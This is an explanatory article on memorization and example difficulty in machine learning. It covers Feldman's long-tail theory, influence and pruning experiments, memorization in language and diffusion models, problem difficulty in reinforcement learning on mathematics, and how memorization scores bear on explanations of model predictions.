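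### When the label may be wrong

Label noise reduces the benefit of fitting an example seen once, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Feldman multiplies the penalty for a mistake by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. With two possible labels and a given label that is correct 90% of the time, the margin is 0.8. In the example above, the penalty for failing on the 200 useful subpopulations falls from 20 points to 16.

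A learner should sometimes fit a label that is probably wrong. Suppose a label in a ten-class problem has a 40% chance of being correct, and the other 60% is spread evenly over the other nine classes. Each of those classes has less than a 7% chance of being correct, so the given label is still the best guess.

This argument applies only to examples whose labels the learner can't check against similar ones. It doesn't apply to a generic chair labelled "not a chair", because the learner can compare it with other chairs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also warns that memorizing wrong patterns may make a model worse when the noise rate is high.

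### What the theory assumes

The theorem is about fitting the training labels. Fitting a label requires memorization only when the rest of the data doesn't determine that label, or when the learner can't find the rule that determines it.

The basic model also treats every subpopulation as a single point that can occur again, but new photographs are almost never identical to training photographs. Changing any trained network's answers for the exact training photographs would leave its test accuracy practically unchanged. For real data, Feldman therefore also assumes that a model's predictions for a training photograph are similar to its predictions for other members of the same subpopulation, which he calls coupling. He represents the strength of coupling by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the penalty for each mistake by it. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the 20 points in the example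 become 10.

Coupling clearly holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier if members of a subpopulation are closer to each other than to anything else. Feldman proves that it also holds for some linear classifiers when the data has very many dimensions and the subpopulations are almost unrelated. He doesn't prove it for deep networks, but he expects it to hold because their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier.

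The other assumptions are that each subpopulation has one label and doesn't overlap with the others, that its label gives no information about its frequency, and that new data comes from the same mixture as the training data. The survey describes a later information-theoretic proof that learners must memorize examples seen once to come close to the best possible accuracy, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. The proofs show that memorization can be necessary, but experiments are needed to determine how much it matters for photographs.

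### Why smaller groups lose more

Feldman calculates what happens when a learner can't raise any example's memorization score above 0.5. The table shows the results for ten classes and a Zipf distribution:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from limited memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
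| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combines a group like that in the first row with a smaller group like that in the second, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy under the same limit. A group with more varied data, as in the third row, also loses about twice as much. Private training with $\varepsilon \approx 1.8$ causes the same losses in this model. Feldman suggests using weaker limits for the groups that lose the most, if the benefit justifies the added privacy risk.

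Some indirect evidence existed before anyone tested the theory. Feldman cites networks that reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 92.8% on SVHN with ordinary training, but 98% and 82.7% with private training. But private training adds noise to everything a network learns, so not all of the drop in accuracy comes from reduced memorization.

Arpit and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that networks don't need to memorize. They based this on finding that some regularization methods, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, made networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly affected their test accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must have memorized many of those labels. Regularization can make it harder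 for a network to memorize a whole dataset of random labels and still leave it able to memorize the exceptions in a real dataset.

### Removing the memorized examples

To test the theory directly, Feldman and Zhang first removed all training examples with memorization scores above a threshold, retrained the network, and compared its test accuracy with that of a network trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. On ImageNet, removing the roughly 32% of examples with scores of at least 0.3 reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random 32%.

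In CIFAR-100, 36% of the training examples had memorization scores above 0.25. Memorization was much less common in MNIST, as the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples of each digit.

The ImageNet result shows that the memorized examples are useful as a group, but several factors may have affected the 0.8-point difference. The memorized group includes outliers and mislabeled pictures as well as useful rare ones, so some of its examples may not help or may do harm. A random 32% also contains about a third of the memorized examples, so the two conditions are more alike. The groups may also differ in class balance, since some classes have many more unusual pictures than others.

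The test also removes the pictures, whereas the theory is about memorizing their labels. A rare picture could improve the network's internal features and so help it classify many unrelated pictures. Removing that picture would then reduce accuracy even if memorizing its label had no benefit. To separate these explanations, Feldman and Zhang looked at which test pictures each memorized example helped the network classify.

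The removal result may also extend to text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on three language tasks. It used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. Removing the most memorized examples reduced test accuracy more than removing random ones. This test has the same limitation, because it removes the text along with its label.

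### Pairs of similar pictures

If memorizing a rare example helps with its subpopulation, some test pictures should depend on one particular training picture. Feldman and Zhang measured this dependence as the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$:

$$\operatorname{infl}(i, j) = \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \text{ after training without } i]$$

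They estimated each training picture's influence on each test picture from the models they had already trained on random 70% subsets to compute memorization scores. They counted a training picture and a test picture as a highly influential pair if both had the same label, the training picture's memorization score was at least 0.25, and its influence on the test picture was at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
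|---|---|---|---|
| Highly influential pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test pictures in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Random error in the estimates is unlikely to explain these pairs. With 2,000 ImageNet models, the standard error of an influence estimate is at most about 0.024, so the threshold is more than six standard errors above zero. Chance still partly determines which pairs near the threshold qualify. Two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other.

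Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and trained 100 new networks. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. These test pictures accounted for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point drop, so removing the training pictures had little effect on the rest of the test set. This is much better evidence for the theory than the first removal test, because if the removed pictures had improved the network's features in general, accuracy would have fallen on many other test pictures too.

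Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets, because memorizing one copy of a photograph helps with another. When an influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of these pairs looked very similar but didn't come from the same set. But the pairs above 0.4 have the largest influences, so they may account for considerably more than a fifth of the benefit.

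Usynin and colleagues emphasize that a high memorization score doesn't show that an example helps with any test picture. In CIFAR-100, fewer than 6% of the examples with scores above 0.25 appear in an influential pair. The rest could still be valuable in the long run, because the test set has only 10,000 pictures and may contain none similar to them. For example, a subpopulation that makes up 1/50,000 of all pictures has about an 18% chance of appearing in the test set.

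Memorization might also help with combinations of features that never appear in training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* argues that a model can memorize rare features from separate examples and use them together. Feldman's theory doesn't cover this benefit, since it counts only improvements within the memorized example's own subpopulation. The evidence for the benefit comes from a linear model and small experiments, which show that the effect is possible but not how common it is in ordinary data.

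### Training on easy or hard examples

If rare examples are especially useful, a network with a limited training set might perform best when trained only on them. To test this, Carlini and colleagues ranked the training examples by the size of the perturbation needed to change their labels. They then trained networks on 5,000 consecutive examples from different parts of the ranking and evaluated them on the ordinary test set.

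Training on the 5,000 most extreme outliers in MNIST gave nearly 99% accuracy, and outliers were better than typical examples throughout. On CIFAR-10, the best set began at the 60th percentile of typicality (100 is the most typical) and gave 77%. Examples away from the outlier end also worked better on Fashion-MNIST. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a network benefits most from MNIST's hardest digits because most of the dataset is so easy, but that 5,000 unusual photographs are too few to learn a hard task from.

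The outliers may do badly on CIFAR-10 partly because their labels are misleading, not just because the pictures are unusual. About 10% of the 5,000 most extreme outliers met Carlini and colleagues' definition of memorized exceptions, which include mislabelled and ambiguous images. When the team deliberately mislabelled 10% of a training set, accuracy fell by about 10%, whichever part of the ranking the examples came from.

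In a second experiment, Carlini and colleagues varied the size of the training set, starting from either the most typical examples or the most extreme outliers. On MNIST, training on outliers gave higher accuracy at every size. Typical examples worked better for smaller training sets on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but outliers worked better above roughly 10,000 examples for Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Networks trained only on typical examples still did extremely well on typical test images, so their lower overall accuracy came mainly from errors on outlier test images.

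On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on 5,000 typical examples were also harder to fool with small pixel changes than networks trained on 5,000 outliers, and about as hard to fool as networks trained on all the data. This is not very surprising, because Carlini and colleagues had chosen the typical examples for being hard to alter enough to change their predicted class.

Jiang and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest C-scores from full training sets. This helped on SVHN for roughly the first 10,000 removals, but on CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, it was no better than removing random examples.

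### Removing the easy examples

Data pruning usually removes the easiest examples first. Toneva and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 examples with the fewest forgetting events, and could discard about 30% of the training set without losing test accuracy. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced accuracy. The network had never forgotten most of the discarded examples, and it could probably learn the same patterns from many similar examples that remained.

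Counting forgetting events requires a long training run, so later work looked for scores that are available sooner. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced two such scores, EL2N and GraNd. Using EL2N scores computed a few epochs into training, they removed half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improved test accuracy. They also reported that GraNd could identify useful examples before training began, which would have meant that scoring needed very little compute.

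In 2023, Andreas Kirsch reproduced the EL2N result and found that GraNd was useful later in training, but he could not reproduce the second result. Pruning with GraNd scores from untrained networks worked no better than random pruning, and those scores mostly reflected the overall size of an image's pixel values. He traced the problem to a bug in the software that restored saved checkpoints, so the original "untrained" scores had probably come from networks that had already been trained. The failure makes sense, since an untrained network has no information about which images are typical of the dataset.

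In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple linear classifier and found that, when pruning a training set, it is best to keep the hard examples if data is plentiful and the easy ones if it is scarce. Experiments with neural networks supported this, and it matches the crossovers that Carlini and colleagues had found. Sorscher and colleagues also compared ten pruning scores on ImageNet, and most that had worked well on smaller datasets did poorly there.

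### Why the best choice changes

The results fit together if the value of an example depends on what the rest of the training set already teaches. The following invented figures show the effect of adding 100 examples in three situations:

| 100 added examples | Share of test pictures they help with | Accuracy on those pictures | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pictures, starting from none | 80% | 10% to 60% | 40 points |
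| Typical pictures, when there are already 5,000 | 80% | 98.0% to 98.1% | 0.08 points |
| One picture from each of 100 rare groups | 5% | 20% to 70% | 2.5 points |

The first typical pictures are by far the most valuable, but later ones add almost nothing. Rare pictures then become the better choice, even though they help with only a small part of the test set. A rare picture helps with others like it only if the network has also learned useful features, such as edges, textures and shapes, which it can learn from typical pictures. Feldman calls this link between a rare picture and others like it "coupling", and it is probably weak in a network that has seen little data.

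Rare pictures with wrong labels may not improve accuracy, or may reduce it. The best training set therefore depends on the amount of data, the difficulty of the task and the number of wrong labels. This explains why outliers are best for MNIST at any size, why they help on CIFAR-10 only with a larger training set, and why SVHN benefits from removing some of them. A pruning rule that works on one dataset should also be tested again before it is used on another.

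Anyone planning to prune a dataset also has to account for the compute needed to score it. If the scores come from a full training run on all the data, pruning saves compute only if people then train many more networks on the smaller dataset. They should also check accuracy for each group separately, because a pruning method can preserve average accuracy while removing most of the examples of a rare group.

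### When memorization hides a misleading shortcut

Memorization can do harm when a dataset contains a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no reliable connection to it. In Waterbirds, the background is such a pattern. Suppose 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A network can classify these by their backgrounds and memorize the other 5% one by one, reaching 100% training accuracy while learning almost nothing about birds.

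Once the network fits every label, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so training no longer pushes the network towards a better rule. Its accuracy is about 95% on new pictures with the same mixture of backgrounds, but about 50% when half of the new pictures have the opposite background.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They conclude that spurious correlations are particularly harmful when combined with memorization, because the network can fit the exceptions without learning the pattern that would explain them. Their remedy uses predictions for held-out examples to estimate what a network would output without memorizing. It then adjusts the network's outputs during training so that the network has to learn something more reliable than the spurious correlation.

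Feldman's theory and this argument are compatible, because they make different assumptions about what the network learns from a memorized example. If memorizing one waterbird on land helps the network recognise others, coupling is strong and memorization is useful. If the network instead identifies that photograph by an irrelevant detail, such as an oddly shaped branch, coupling is weak and the network will still misclassify the next waterbird on land. Feldman's theory also assumes that new data has the same mixture of subpopulations as the training data, so it doesn't cover a change in backgrounds.

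Larger networks can make the problem worse. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing a network's size well beyond what it needed to fit the training data could improve average accuracy but reduce accuracy on minority groups. Giving the minority examples more weight didn't solve this in very large networks. Discarding many of the majority examples worked better, because a network that relied on the shortcut then had to memorize a larger share of its training data. Removing typical examples can therefore improve accuracy on minority groups as well as save compute, if those examples support a misleading pattern.

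Removing difficult examples can make generalisation worse. Suppose a Waterbirds training set has 950 pictures of birds on matching backgrounds and 50 on mismatched ones, and someone deletes the 5% with the highest loss because they look like labelling errors. If the network relies on backgrounds, most of the deleted pictures will be correctly labelled birds on mismatched backgrounds. In the worst case, all 50 are deleted, and the background then predicts every remaining label.

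Keeping only the high-loss pictures is also risky, because it may discard pictures of rare birds that the network has not learned to recognise. These pictures can have a low loss when the birds appear on their usual backgrounds.

Mulchandani and Kim (2025) report in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a small number of the training examples that contain the misleading feature. Their method removes small subsets of the data that include these examples, and doesn't require anyone to mark which pictures contain the feature.

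## Memorization in language models and image generators

In image classifiers, atypical pictures have the highest memorization scores, and the long-tail theory explains why memorizing them can improve accuracy. Two studies from 2026 seem to show the opposite for models that generate images or text, reporting that these models memorize common material sooner or more easily than rare material. Whether the findings conflict depends on what each study measured.

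### Counterfactual memorization

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It may complete a phrase correctly because it trained on one particular document, or because the phrase appears in thousands of them. Zhang, Jagielski and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, separated these cases by adapting the memorization score for classifiers. The score of a text $x$ is

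$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(\mathcal{A}(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(\mathcal{A}(S'), x)\right]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data that includes $x$, $S'$ is a random subset that doesn't, and $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is a model trained on $S$. The performance measure $M$ is the fraction of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. Suppose models correctly predict 60% of a document's tokens if they trained on it and 25% if they didn't, which gives the document a score of 0.35. A page written from a common template might have figures of 92% and 90% and score only 0.02, even though models can predict nearly all of it.

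For each of three collections (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia), Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters each. Each model trained on a random 25% of about 2 million texts, so about 100 models trained on any given text and about 300 did not.

Models correctly predicted 47.59% of tokens in the news articles they had trained on and 31.09% in the others, so the average memorization score was probably about 0.165. The highest scores went to unconventional text, such as tables, passages in capital letters and documents in several languages. A list of greyhound racing tips scored 0.63, a report about a student's suspension 0.28, and a template article about stock options 0.04. Memorization was highest at intermediate difficulty. The hardest texts, many of them garbled, had low scores because even models that trained on them couldn't predict them well.

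About 38,000 of the news articles had near-duplicates in the collection. Among these, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Training each model on a random 25% of the articles may partly explain why the correlation wasn't stronger. As with near-duplicate pictures, a random subset that lacks a text often lacks its duplicate too. If a text has one duplicate, 75% of the models that lack the text also lack the duplicate. If it has ten, only about 6% of the models that lack the text also lack all ten. The method is therefore much better at filtering out text with many copies than text with one or two.

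The texts with the highest memorization scores were not the most useful for predicting new text. Above a score of 0.4, a training text's largest influence on any validation text dropped markedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these texts are junk, which a model can only memorize without learning anything else from it. They deliberately trained for 60 epochs, although validation accuracy began to fall after about five. Large language models usually train for far fewer epochs, so memorization scores would probably be lower for them.

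### Discounting common text with fewer models

Training 400 large language models is impractical. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models are enough for an estimate that is correct on average, if each text has an even chance of being in the training set. But the estimate for any one text is noisy, because it depends on one random split and two training runs.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining altogether. They divide a training passage into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$, and compare the suffix's probability after its own prefix with its average probability after $c$ random prefixes $q_i$:

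$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder. If the name has a probability of 0.2 after this prompt and 0.01 on average, the ratio of the two probabilities is 20. For a rare name with a probability of 0.2 after this prompt and one in a million on average, the ratio is 200,000.

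On 50 passages from Wikipedia, the logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. For the largest OPT and Llama models they studied, Tiwari and colleagues found that 55% to 90% of the sequences that a reproduction test would count as memorized were statistically common. So were around 40% of the sequences in a public test set, even though each occurs only once in the training data. However, the ratio can't detect every kind of generalization. For example, "5, 6, 7, 8" is far more likely after "1, 2, 3, 4" than after a random prefix, but a model can produce it by counting.

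### What diffusion models copy first

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted training examples. It generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained such models on artificial strings whose rarity they could calculate exactly.

A simple grammar produced the strings. It starts with one of six symbols and replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols in each of four rounds, giving a string of 16 symbols. Each symbol has four possible pairs, and the grammar can produce about 6.44 billion strings. The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings.

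To make some strings rarer than others, the researchers gave the four pairs unequal probabilities in one of the rounds, such as 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. They measured a string's rarity by its log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities of all the choices that produced it. If the unequal choices come in the second round, which replaces two symbols, a string with the most common pair both times is 16 times as likely as one with the rarest pair both times.

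At each checkpoint, the model generated 100,000 strings. A training string's memorization time was the first checkpoint at which it appeared among them. The models first learned the grammar and produced new valid strings, then began to copy the training set. Common strings appeared earlier on average, with mean memorization time falling roughly linearly as log-likelihood rose. This held for networks with 25 million and 409 million parameters, but not when the unequal choices were in the first round.

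Chance can't explain the copies. Under the second-round probabilities above, a model that followed the grammar perfectly but stored no strings would generate about one training string for every two checkpoints. The order probably arises because common strings share more of their parts with other strings, so the model is trained more often to produce those parts. Repetition can't explain the order, since every training string was unique.

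The models also copied parts before they copied whole strings. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured this by how far the rate of copied parts exceeded the rate expected from the grammar. If $N_g$ is the number of valid parts generated under a rule, $N_c$ the number of these that are in the training set, and $f$ the fraction of all valid parts that are in the training set, then

$$\lambda = \frac{N_c - N_g f}{N_g(1 - f)}$$

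For example, if the training set contains 30% of the valid parts but accounts for 51% of those generated, $\lambda$ is 0.3. $\lambda$ rose before complete copies became noticeable, and rose fastest for parts made with the most common rules. Around the time copying began, the models also generated common parts too often and rare ones too seldom. Removing duplicate examples from a dataset is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of copying.

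The researchers then trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA. They estimated each photograph's rarity from 38 labelled attributes, such as baldness, and how often these occur together. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. The model again copied photographs with common attributes earlier. With 1,000 photographs, the pattern was slightly less regular, and 98% of the generated images were eventually copies.

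### Frequent and rare text

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, studied frequency in language models while varying how strongly training encouraged memorization. They mixed the usual loss with a second one that divides the model's raw token scores by 0.1, which makes it much more costly for a wrong token to outscore the right one:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{sharpened}}$$

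Training is normal at $\alpha = 0$. The frequency experiment used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and sorted training passages into three equal groups by average token frequency. It gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage and measured its loss on the next 16. A lower loss counted as stronger memorization.

| Passages | Loss at $\alpha = 0$ | Loss at $\alpha = 0.8$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
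| High frequency | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle frequency | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorize. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because passages made of common words are easier to predict whether or not a model has trained on them. They did not compare these passages with similar ones left out of training, so the losses could reflect either memorization or ordinary skill at predicting text. The groups also reflect how common the tokens are, not how often a passage was repeated.

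The middle-frequency group has the lowest loss, so loss doesn't rise or fall steadily with frequency. The rare passages improved most when $\alpha$ increased, by 19% compared with 16% for the high-frequency ones. If the improvement came from memorization, increasing $\alpha$ had its largest effect on rare text.

### Different measures of the same training run

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether the choice of measure can reverse the order. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. For each one, they also trained a model on data that contained no copies of it. They then applied three definitions of when memorization begins:

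- Recollection: the loss on the string falls below a fixed threshold, here 0.2.
- Counterfactual: the loss falls below that of the model trained without the string, at the same epoch.
- Contextual: the loss falls below the lowest loss that the model trained without the string ever reaches.

By the recollection measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the reverse order. A frequent string shares more of its grammatical rules with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without training on it. Its loss therefore has to fall further before it counts as memorized under these two measures.

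The contextual measure is the stricter of the two that compare models trained with and without the string. Suppose the model trained without the string reaches a lowest loss of 0.5 on it, but this loss has risen to 0.8 by the time the model trained with the string reaches 0.2. The counterfactual score is $(0.8 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$, and the contextual score is $(0.5 - 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6$.

Ghosh and colleagues report an exception to this exact reversal in another language. When they compared the most frequent 10% of strings with the least frequent 10%, recollection still showed more memorization of frequent strings, but the other two measures showed almost no difference. They estimated these scores from unseen strings of similar frequency instead of retraining for each string.

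### How much of the conflict remains

The result for frequent text is consistent with the classifier results because the two use different measures. A low loss on a common passage is like a classifier's high confidence on an image of a generic chair, and that image still has a low memorization score. Classifiers also learn typical examples first, so it isn't surprising that a generator's loss falls sooner on common material.

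This explains only part of the diffusion result. Memorization time doesn't subtract what a model would do without the example, but that baseline is close to zero here. Even the most common strings in the example above have only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing among 100,000 strings from a model that has learned only the grammar. If a model can copy a common string exactly but not yet a rare one, the common string has the higher counterfactual score for exact reproduction at that point in training.

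The remaining difference comes from what the models have to produce. A classifier that has learned what chairs look like can already label a generic chair correctly, but a generator that has learned the grammar still has to store which of billions of valid strings were in its training set. Familiar parts make a common string easier to store, but don't distinguish it from other valid strings. With a measure that gives partial credit, such as loss or accuracy per token, a common string might still have a lower counterfactual score than a rare one, because a model trained without it would already predict many of its parts.

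The diffusion result also concerns the order in which examples are memorized, while the classifier scores usually describe finished models. Over 95% of the largest string model's outputs were eventually copies, so rare strings may catch up. Memorization time depends on how often a model generates a string unprompted, so a rare string that the model has stored but seldom produces would seem to be memorized late.

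Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether models that predict the next token have the same tendency, and cite several studies in which language models memorized rare or atypical texts disproportionately often. Results may also vary between kinds of image generator. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) studied variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, and found highly memorized MNIST digits both among those the model assigned a high probability and among those it assigned a low one.

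### Difficulty as the share of successful attempts

Language models also train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With $k$ attempts and rewards $R_i$, the natural measure of difficulty is the success rate:

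$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

A classifier trains on the correct label even if it would never have predicted it, so a hard example can have a large effect on the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a successful solution itself. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

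Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With eight attempts, the values are:

| Successful attempts | $A_i$ for each success | $A_i$ for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The hardest problems have no effect on the model until an attempt succeeds, and then that one attempt has a large effect. Unlike a wrong label, a wrong reference answer may have no effect, because the model may never produce that answer. The problem then looks like a very hard one.

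A problem's success rate estimates its difficulty for one model at one stage of training, and it changes as the model improves. The estimate is also noisy when based on few attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 17% chance of failing eight times in a row.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped problems by how the original model did in eight attempts at each, then trained two mathematical language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on each group. Problems of medium difficulty improved the models most. Easy problems gave smaller but steady gains, and hard problems, which the original model had failed in all eight attempts, helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset.

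The paper also trained models on one problem at a time, using ten from each group. Some hard problems improved performance on other problems, but many reduced it, sometimes below the original model's, possibly because the model can get the right answer by bad reasoning. On one geometry problem, it wrote only "40" and received the full reward. GRPO then reinforces the guess as strongly as it would a valid solution.

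Hard problems became more useful when the researchers rewrote them to be solved backwards. They replaced a number in the question with an unknown, supplied the original answer, and asked the model to find the missing number. The table compares accuracy after training on three sets of problems:

| Test | Full dataset | Hard problems | Rewritten hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 40.96% | 39.76% | 43.37% |
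| MATH-500 | 72.20% | 65.00% | 68.40% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00% | 3.33% | 13.33% |
| MinervaMath | 25.37% | 15.81% | 26.47% |
| OlympiadBench | 34.82% | 30.65% | 32.74% |

The AIME figures are only three, one and four correct answers out of 30, so they are weak evidence on their own. Rewriting also produced up to two new questions for every number in a problem, and some of the benefit may come from this extra variety. But training on the rewritten problems gave better results than training on the originals on all five tests, which suggests that a hard problem can still be useful if the model can reach a correct solution often enough to learn from it.

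## Using the scores to check explanations

Researchers call an explanation of a model's prediction plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In a 2021 survey of interpretability research, Hase and Shen describe an experiment in which 1,058 people guessed the ages of faces in photographs. Some of them saw a model's guess and a saliency map. The map was genuine, came from a version of the model trained on misleading data, or was random. People trusted the model about equally whichever map they saw, and some found maps reasonable even when they highlighted the background instead of the face.

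Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is seldom a known right answer. Researchers can create one, for example by adding an artificial word that determines a text's label, and then check whether the explanation identifies that word. But Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) point out in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that this gives the right answer only for the added word, not for the rest of the text. Difficulty scores offer partial information from outside the explanation. For instance, a memorization score shows whether models needed a training example to predict its label.

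### An argument from memorization

Suppose a network labels a picture of the iron throne "chair", and someone explains this by pointing to the throne's seat, back and armrests. Networks trained without that picture predict a different label from the same pixels, so those features can't be the whole reason for the prediction. A complete explanation also has to mention the effect of training on that picture.

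This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and a good objection is that a memorized prediction may still use ordinary features. Training on the throne might teach the network to give armrests more weight when they appear next to swords. A saliency map that highlights the armrests would then be faithful, because it shows which pixels the output depends on, not how the network came to depend on them.

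*Reason to Rote* (2025) supports the objection. It traced the internal connections that models use to answer new questions correctly and to reproduce wrong labels memorized in training. The two sets of connections overlapped substantially. A high memorization score is therefore evidence against the claim that general class features were enough, but not against a claim about which pixels the network used.

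A low score doesn't confirm an explanation either, because what the network learned from other examples may be a misleading shortcut. A network that recognises landbirds by their backgrounds can classify a common image of a landbird on land without memorizing it, but a map that highlights the bird would still be wrong.

The score also describes a training procedure, whereas most explanations describe one trained network. Hase and Shen observe that papers on feature importance rarely distinguish between the two. A score like the rare chair's 0.69 doesn't show whether one particular network needed the picture, so the check is most informative when the memorization score is close to 0 or 1.

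A more direct test would compare saliency maps from networks trained with and without a given picture. If the maps look alike but the predicted labels differ, the maps leave out whatever changed the prediction. None of the studies described here ran this test on individual memorized examples.

The closest experiment is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which Hase and Shen summarize. It trained networks on randomized labels until they reached at least 95% training accuracy, so they must have memorized most of those labels. Plain gradient maps changed when the labels were random, but Integrated Gradients and gradient times input kept highlighting much of the same structure. Both of these methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the outline of the picture can remain visible whatever the network has learned.

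### Tracing memorization to parts of an example

The objection would be easier to assess if researchers knew which parts of an example a model had memorized. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang developed a method for this. They started from self-influence, which estimates how much the probability of an example's label would fall if the example counted slightly less in training:

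$$M(z) = -\nabla_\theta P(y \mid x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The gradient of the loss $L$ shows how training on the example moves the model's parameters, and the gradient of $P$ shows how the probability of its label changes with each parameter. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. Its inverse reduces the estimated effect in directions where changing the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

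To divide the memorization of a text among its words, the method takes four steps:

1. Make a blank version of the text, with a placeholder in place of every word.
2. Estimate how the probability of the label would change if the blank version replaced a little of the text's weight in training.
3. Move from the blank version to the real text in 50 small steps, and calculate how each word contributes to the estimate along the way.
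4. Add up the contributions for each word. Together, the words' scores equal the estimate for the whole text.

To test the method, Zheng and Jiang took the 10% of training examples with the highest self-influence and replaced their highest-scoring words with placeholders. They then measured how much less the altered text $z'$ influenced the prediction for the original text $z$:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{I(z, z) - I(z', z)}{I(z, z)}$$

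If the influence falls from 10 to 4, the reduction is 60%. Replacing the words that the method selected reduced the influence much more than replacing random words, until almost 90% of the words had been replaced. However, the test uses the same influence estimate as the method, so it shows that the selected words account for the estimate but doesn't show that a model retrained without them would memorize less.

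The highest-scoring parts often pointed towards the wrong label. In a negative film review, they included the words "tremendous promise". Positive phrases made up 35.8% of the most memorized tenth of negative reviews and 14.9% of the least memorized tenth. Zheng and Jiang also found this pattern in a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog that looked like a horse. The body had high memorization scores, while the head, which was typical of dogs, had negative ones.

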